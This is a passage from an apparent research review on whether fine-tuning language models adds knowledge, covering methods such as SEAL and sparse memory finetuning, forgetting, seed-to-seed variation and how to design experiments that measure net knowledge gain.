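Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write better text for its own fine-tuning. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes several lists of things that follow from it. SEAL fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each list, then asks each copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of list that led to the best answers.

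In the SEAL experiments, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%. Adding the model's own lists raised it to 39.7% before reinforcement learning and 47.0% after, slightly more than the 46.3% reached with lists written by the much stronger GPT-4.1. The questions did not appear in the training text, so these gains also held when the wording changed. When the model was trained on 200 passages together, it answered 43.8% of the questions correctly.

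When SEAL updated a model on one passage after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, although it never collapsed completely. SEAL includes nothing designed to prevent this. *STABLE* (2025) tests each update for forgetting before keeping it, and rejects or weakens those that do too much damage. *Self-Tuning* (2025), by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, adds exercises in memorising, understanding and reflecting to each new document. They report better learning on models such as Llama 2 7B and good retention of old knowledge.

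### Updating only a few parameters

If interference causes forgetting, it should help to store new facts in parameters that old facts rarely use. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, built a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which one feed-forward layer is replaced by a memory of a million slots. Each token reads only a few dozen slots per lookup. During fine-tuning, the program scores every slot $i$ and updates only the 500 with the highest scores:

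$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the model reads slot $i$ while processing the new text, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000), and $n_i is the number of those batches for which the model reads the slot. A slot that the model reads for every batch of ordinary text scores zero, so the program does not change it. The highest scores go to slots that the model reads often for the new text but seldom for ordinary text.

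The team taught the model 1,000 TriviaQA facts one at a time, as paraphrased statements, and tested it with questions. They measured forgetting on Natural Questions by how many words the model's answers shared with the right ones. This score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method, which learned at least as many of the new facts. The 89% fall is much larger than anything Kaplan and colleagues saw. Training on one fact at a time is harsher than mixing thousands together, and it probably damaged the model's ability to answer questions at all as well as its store of facts.

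Updating every slot the model read while processing the new text caused more forgetting, as did choosing slots without regard to their use in ordinary text. The benefit therefore depends on which parameters change and how many. The main drawback is that most existing models have no such memory. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models and reports that they learned TriviaQA and SimpleQA facts quickly, with little forgetting. In the same tests, ordinary fine-tuning taught the models little and severely damaged their performance on mathematics problems.

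## What one training run can and cannot prove

Training the same model on the same facts with a different seed can give a different result. How much this matters for a conclusion drawn from a single run depends on what the conclusion claims. "Training can enlarge what a model knows" could mean any of these:

- **The possibility claim:** training can turn at least one unknown fact into a known one.
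- **The average claim:** a particular procedure does this reliably, so that on average over many runs the model comes to know more of the facts it trains on.
- **The net claim:** the procedure leaves the model with fewer unknown facts overall, after subtracting the facts it forgets.
- **The general claim:** learning reduces the number of unknown facts, whatever the model, the facts or the procedure.

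A single well-measured run can prove the possibility claim, but none of the others.

### One fact is enough for the possibility claim

Suppose researchers train a model on the birthday of a poet they have invented. Before training, none of the model's 200 answers about the date is right. After training, 190 of 200 are right, even though the questions are worded differently from the training text. Guessing could not produce that score, so the model must have learned the date. Another run with a different random seed might fail to teach the date, but the first run would still have succeeded.

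If you test thousands of real facts once before training and once after, some will change label by chance. When Aijaz and colleagues retested a model without training it, about 40% of half-known facts changed label. Testing the apparent successes again with fresh samples would filter out these chance changes.

The result also holds only for the moment of the test. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch for 9,536 steps and inserted a 194-token passage into a single batch at step 200. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a passage gave its tokens about 4% more probability than matching models that had seen a different one. The difference appeared with all eight seeds but was no longer detectable by the end of training. A 4% rise in probability is much weaker than knowledge of a fact, but a fact could fade in the same way if it never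 appeared in training again.

One run can also count against a claim that allows no exceptions. The claim that learning always reduces unknowns already looks false, because most of the fine-tuning set-ups that Pletenev, Marina and colleagues tried did more harm than good. The weaker claim that learning usually reduces unknowns would need evidence from a fair range of models and procedures, because results from one family of models may not carry over to another. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compared Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models trained on the same data and found no overlap between families in the examples they had memorised, although models within a family did overlap.

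### Uncertainty over questions and over runs

Suppose one training run raises a model's accuracy by 7 percentage points on 1,000 test questions. A different 1,000 questions might have given a different figure for the same trained model. A different seed would have produced a different trained model, with a gain of its own. If $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of the change from question to question, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the standard deviation of the gain from run to run, and $N$ the number of questions, the standard error of a gain measured in one run is

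$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{N}}$$

If 15% of the questions go from wrong to right and 8% from right to wrong, $\sigma_q$ is about 47 points. With an invented $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ of 4 points, the errors are:

| Questions | Error from questions | Error from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

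A test with 100,000 questions measures this one trained model almost perfectly, but it gives no information about how the next run would turn out. Only more runs can reduce the error that comes from variation between runs. Averaging four runs would halve that error, from 4 points to 2.

### How much the seed matters

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. They had spent weeks comparing training data and methods by their scores on a 1,000-question test. They then trained one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B three times, changing only the seed. Two runs scored 76.2 and 76.4, and the third scored 68.7. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written. They estimate that confirming their largest difference, 6.3 points,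 would take about 11 runs of each version, and confirming a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40.

The error bar researchers usually report reflects only variation from the choice of questions. Here it was ±3.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that variation from training is roughly twice as large.

Their figure shouldn't be applied directly to factual recall, because the test covered mathematics, common sense and logic. In the low-scoring run, the model also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. The seed may therefore have affected the format of the model's answers more than its ability to solve the problems.

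Other studies found much smaller differences between runs. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy on held-out TriviaQA questions ranged from 52.0% to 52.2% across three seeds for one fine-tuning method, and from 66.5% to 69.9% across four seeds for another. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), one method's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming had standard deviations of 0.3–0.8 points over three runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports that, across three seeds for each of two fine-tuned models, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, varied slightly less than measures of cognitive bias.

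Seeds can matter far more when training is close to failing. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 on data in which 40% of the labels were deliberately wrong, and the seed alone could determine whether training worked or collapsed. No standard allowance for seed variation fits every experiment, so researchers have to measure the variation for their own procedure or a very similar one.

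### Whether different runs learn the same facts

Fine-tuned models, like the pretrained models that van der Wal and colleagues compared, can earn nearly equal scores while giving different answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, average accuracy was 85.1% and hardly changed with the seed, but any two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, average accuracy was 68.4%, but two runs were both right on only 58.0% of the questions, so one run missed about 15% of the questions that another got right. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so lucky guesses probably account for some of these differences.

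Those tasks test how well a model understands language, not which facts it has stored. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) comes closer. The researchers repeated the pretraining of a 1.6-billion-parameter model five times and looked for passages that the model could complete word for word even though they had been filtered out of its training text. Each run produced a similar number of these passages, but apart from a shared core, the passages differed between runs.

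Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained from different seeds differ in their predictions of rare words, which suggests that they also differ in their knowledge of obscure facts. Predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives also varied more between seeds than predictions of words such as "the" and "she". During one stage of early training, the models became better at predicting text while their predictions grew less alike, so improvement doesn't mean that runs are converging on the same knowledge.

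A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on the same new facts with several seeds and compare what each run learned. If two runs each learned 60% of the facts, and chance alone decided which, they would have about 36% of the facts in common. If some facts were easier than others, the overlap could be as high as 60%. A high overlap would mean that a single run shows fairly well which facts the procedure can teach.

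### Three runs with gains of 11, 3 and 7 points

Suppose a team repeats its training with three seeds and measures gains of 11, 3 and 7 percentage points. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 4, so the 95% interval for the average gain is

$$7 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{4}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 7 \pm 9.9$$

or from about −3 to 17. The interval includes zero although every run improved. The multiplier, 4.30, comes from Student's t distribution, and it is large because three runs give only a rough idea of how much runs vary. A standard deviation of 4 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2 to 25. If further runs left the mean and standard deviation unchanged, the interval would narrow to 2–12 with five runs and 4–10 with ten.

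The three gains are still some evidence that the procedure helps on average. If it were as likely to harm the model as to help it, three gains in a row would happen one time in eight.

This calculation also assumes that the gains follow a bell curve, which may not be true of the Greek runs. Two had almost identical gains and one had a far lower gain, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret as a possible occasional failure. If a procedure usually gains 10 points and sometimes loses 5, the average describes neither outcome. Reporting every run is more useful, and with so few runs it takes no more space than reporting the interval.

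### Gains and losses behind an unchanged total

The average claim concerns the facts that a model trains on. For the net claim, researchers also have to count what it loses, fact by fact. In this invented example, two runs start from the same model and are tested on the same 1,000 facts:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Known before and after | 390 | 280 |
| Lost | 10 | 120 |
| Gained | 10 | 120 |
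| Unknown before and after | 590 | 480 |
| Total known after | 400 | 400 |

Both runs start and end with 400 known facts. Run A hardly changed the model, while Run B lost 120 of the original facts (30%) and gained 120 new ones. The new facts would not make up for the loss to someone who relied on the old ones.

A small net gain is harder to detect in a run with many gains and losses. The choice of test facts alone gives the net change a standard error of roughly the square root of gains plus losses, so the 95% margin is about ±9 facts for Run A and ±30 for Run B.

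Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted gains and losses on multiple-choice questions for nearly 30 combinations of model and training. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.8% of the questions and gained 11.4%, so its total hardly changed. Qwen2.5 14B lost 8.0% and gained 8.9%. Llama's results also differed widely between subjects, which its total doesn't show. It lost 25.3% and gained 3.9% on questions about sport and films, but lost 7.3% and gained 19.3% in mathematics.

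These percentages allow for guessing, but probably not by enough. From both the gains and the losses, Harmon and colleagues subtract

$$\frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{k-1}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the accuracies before and after training and $k$ is the number of options. Suppose a model knows the same 60% of the facts throughout and guesses the rest, with four options per question. Its accuracy is 70% both times. Guessing alone would turn 7.5% of the questions from right to wrong and another 7.5% from wrong to right, but the formula subtracts only 3% from each. The net change is still sound, because the same amount comes off both sides.

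Harmon and colleagues also warn that many gains probably reflect knowledge the model already had and could now express more easily. The base models saw worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models did not, so the test changed too.

Testing the untrained model twice is a more direct way to allow for chance. If eight facts moved from unknown to known between the two tests and eight moved the other way, nearly all of Run A's gains and losses could be noise, but very few of Run B's could be.

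### A test that could support the net claim

A convincing test of the net claim could go as follows:

1. Before training, draw facts at random from a defined collection, such as everything stated in a set of Wikipedia articles, whether or not the model knows them. Sample the facts to be trained on separately from the rest, and weight each group by its share of the collection.
2. Label every fact twice, using separate sets of answers. The differences show how often labels change by chance, and the second labelling serves as the baseline.
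3. Train several pairs of runs, fixing the number in advance. Both runs in a pair have the same seed and the same number of updates, but only one receives new facts. The other trains on facts the model already knows, as in the comparison run of Kaplan and colleagues.
4. Test all the models with the same prompts and temperature as before, using wordings that appear nowhere in the training text. Include reversed questions.
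5. Record right answers, false answers and refusals separately.
6. For each run, subtract the facts lost from the facts gained.

To show a net gain in knowledge, the runs with new facts would have to end with more known facts than the starting model, and the interval for that gain across seeds would have to lie above zero. Otherwise, the new facts might only have slowed a general decline. These runs would also have to do better than their comparison runs, because the improvement might otherwise have come from practice at answering questions.

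Pairing the runs by seed makes small effects easier to find. Speck and Shepard's models were identical until the inserted passage, which let them detect the slight effect of one exposure. Paired runs still drift apart. Replacing the single row of text that held the passage eventually moved the parameters 44% as far as changing the seed did, although the models still behaved almost identically.

Researchers need to fix a grading standard for the new wordings beforehand. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on repeated statements of a fact scored 26–28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading on separately written questions about it. The gap was 3–4 points for models trained on varied examples, including restatements and implications of the fact. The choice of grading could therefore decide whether training on repeated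 statements seems to have worked.

Additional runs don't correct a flaw in the test, because the same flaw affects every run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared 12 fine-tuned models, and all of them seemed to have lost some common sense, with an average drop of 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same questions in a format that restricted the form of the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Asking at least some of the questions in a second format would help catch such errors.

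### When repeats cost too much

Few groups can afford to pretrain a large model several times. Itzhak and colleagues say that even fine-tuning is rarely compared across several seeds because of the expense. Expense is a reasonable excuse for not repeating a large pretraining run, but a poor one when the experiment is small. Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko's self-learning cycle made fewer than 90 updates to an adapter, so repeating the training ten times would have cost little.

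Van der Wal and colleagues released their models, so anyone can check which facts differ between seeds without pretraining anything. Small new runs are also affordable, and Speck and Shepard trained 32 models of 124 million parameters. But larger models tend to agree more across seeds, so estimates of the variation from small models may be too high.

Several experiments can also share one large run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) included ten in a single pretraining run, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Together, the experiments changed only 1.8% of the training data. One added facts about fictional people and things, adjusting how often the facts appeared as training went on. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up answering 25% of the questions about these facts correctly. On 10,000 unrelated questions, it scored 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a matching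 model trained without the experiments.

If researchers chose at random which invented facts to include in training and which to leave out, the omitted facts would serve as a control within the same run. This comparison would be excellent evidence for the possibility claim in a large model, and it would show how well the procedure worked across many facts in that run. But all the facts would share one random seed, so the variation between runs would remain unknown.

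Combining several experiments in one training run is less suitable for testing the net claim. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked whether experiments interfere with each other by briefly training a partly trained model on one experiment's data at a time and measuring the outcomes of the others. They found no sign of interference, but they caution against combining experiments that change much of the data or target similar behaviour. Forgetting can affect facts throughout a model, so researchers would struggle to tell which of ten experiments had caused the model to forget a particular fact.

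Another option is to estimate the variation between seeds from cheaper runs and apply it to the expensive one. A single gain of 7 points would be hard to attribute to the seed if similar runs had a standard deviation of 1 point, but it could easily be luck if the standard deviation were 4. This relies on the expensive run varying about as much as the cheaper ones, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos call an assumption when they apply their own figure to other models.

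Very large effects need fewer repeated runs. Active Reading beat repeated training on the original pages by 50 points, far more than the seed variation that any of these studies found in training that had not collapsed. The net change in what a model knows is usually much smaller, because losses offset the gains, so claims about net change need repeated runs most.
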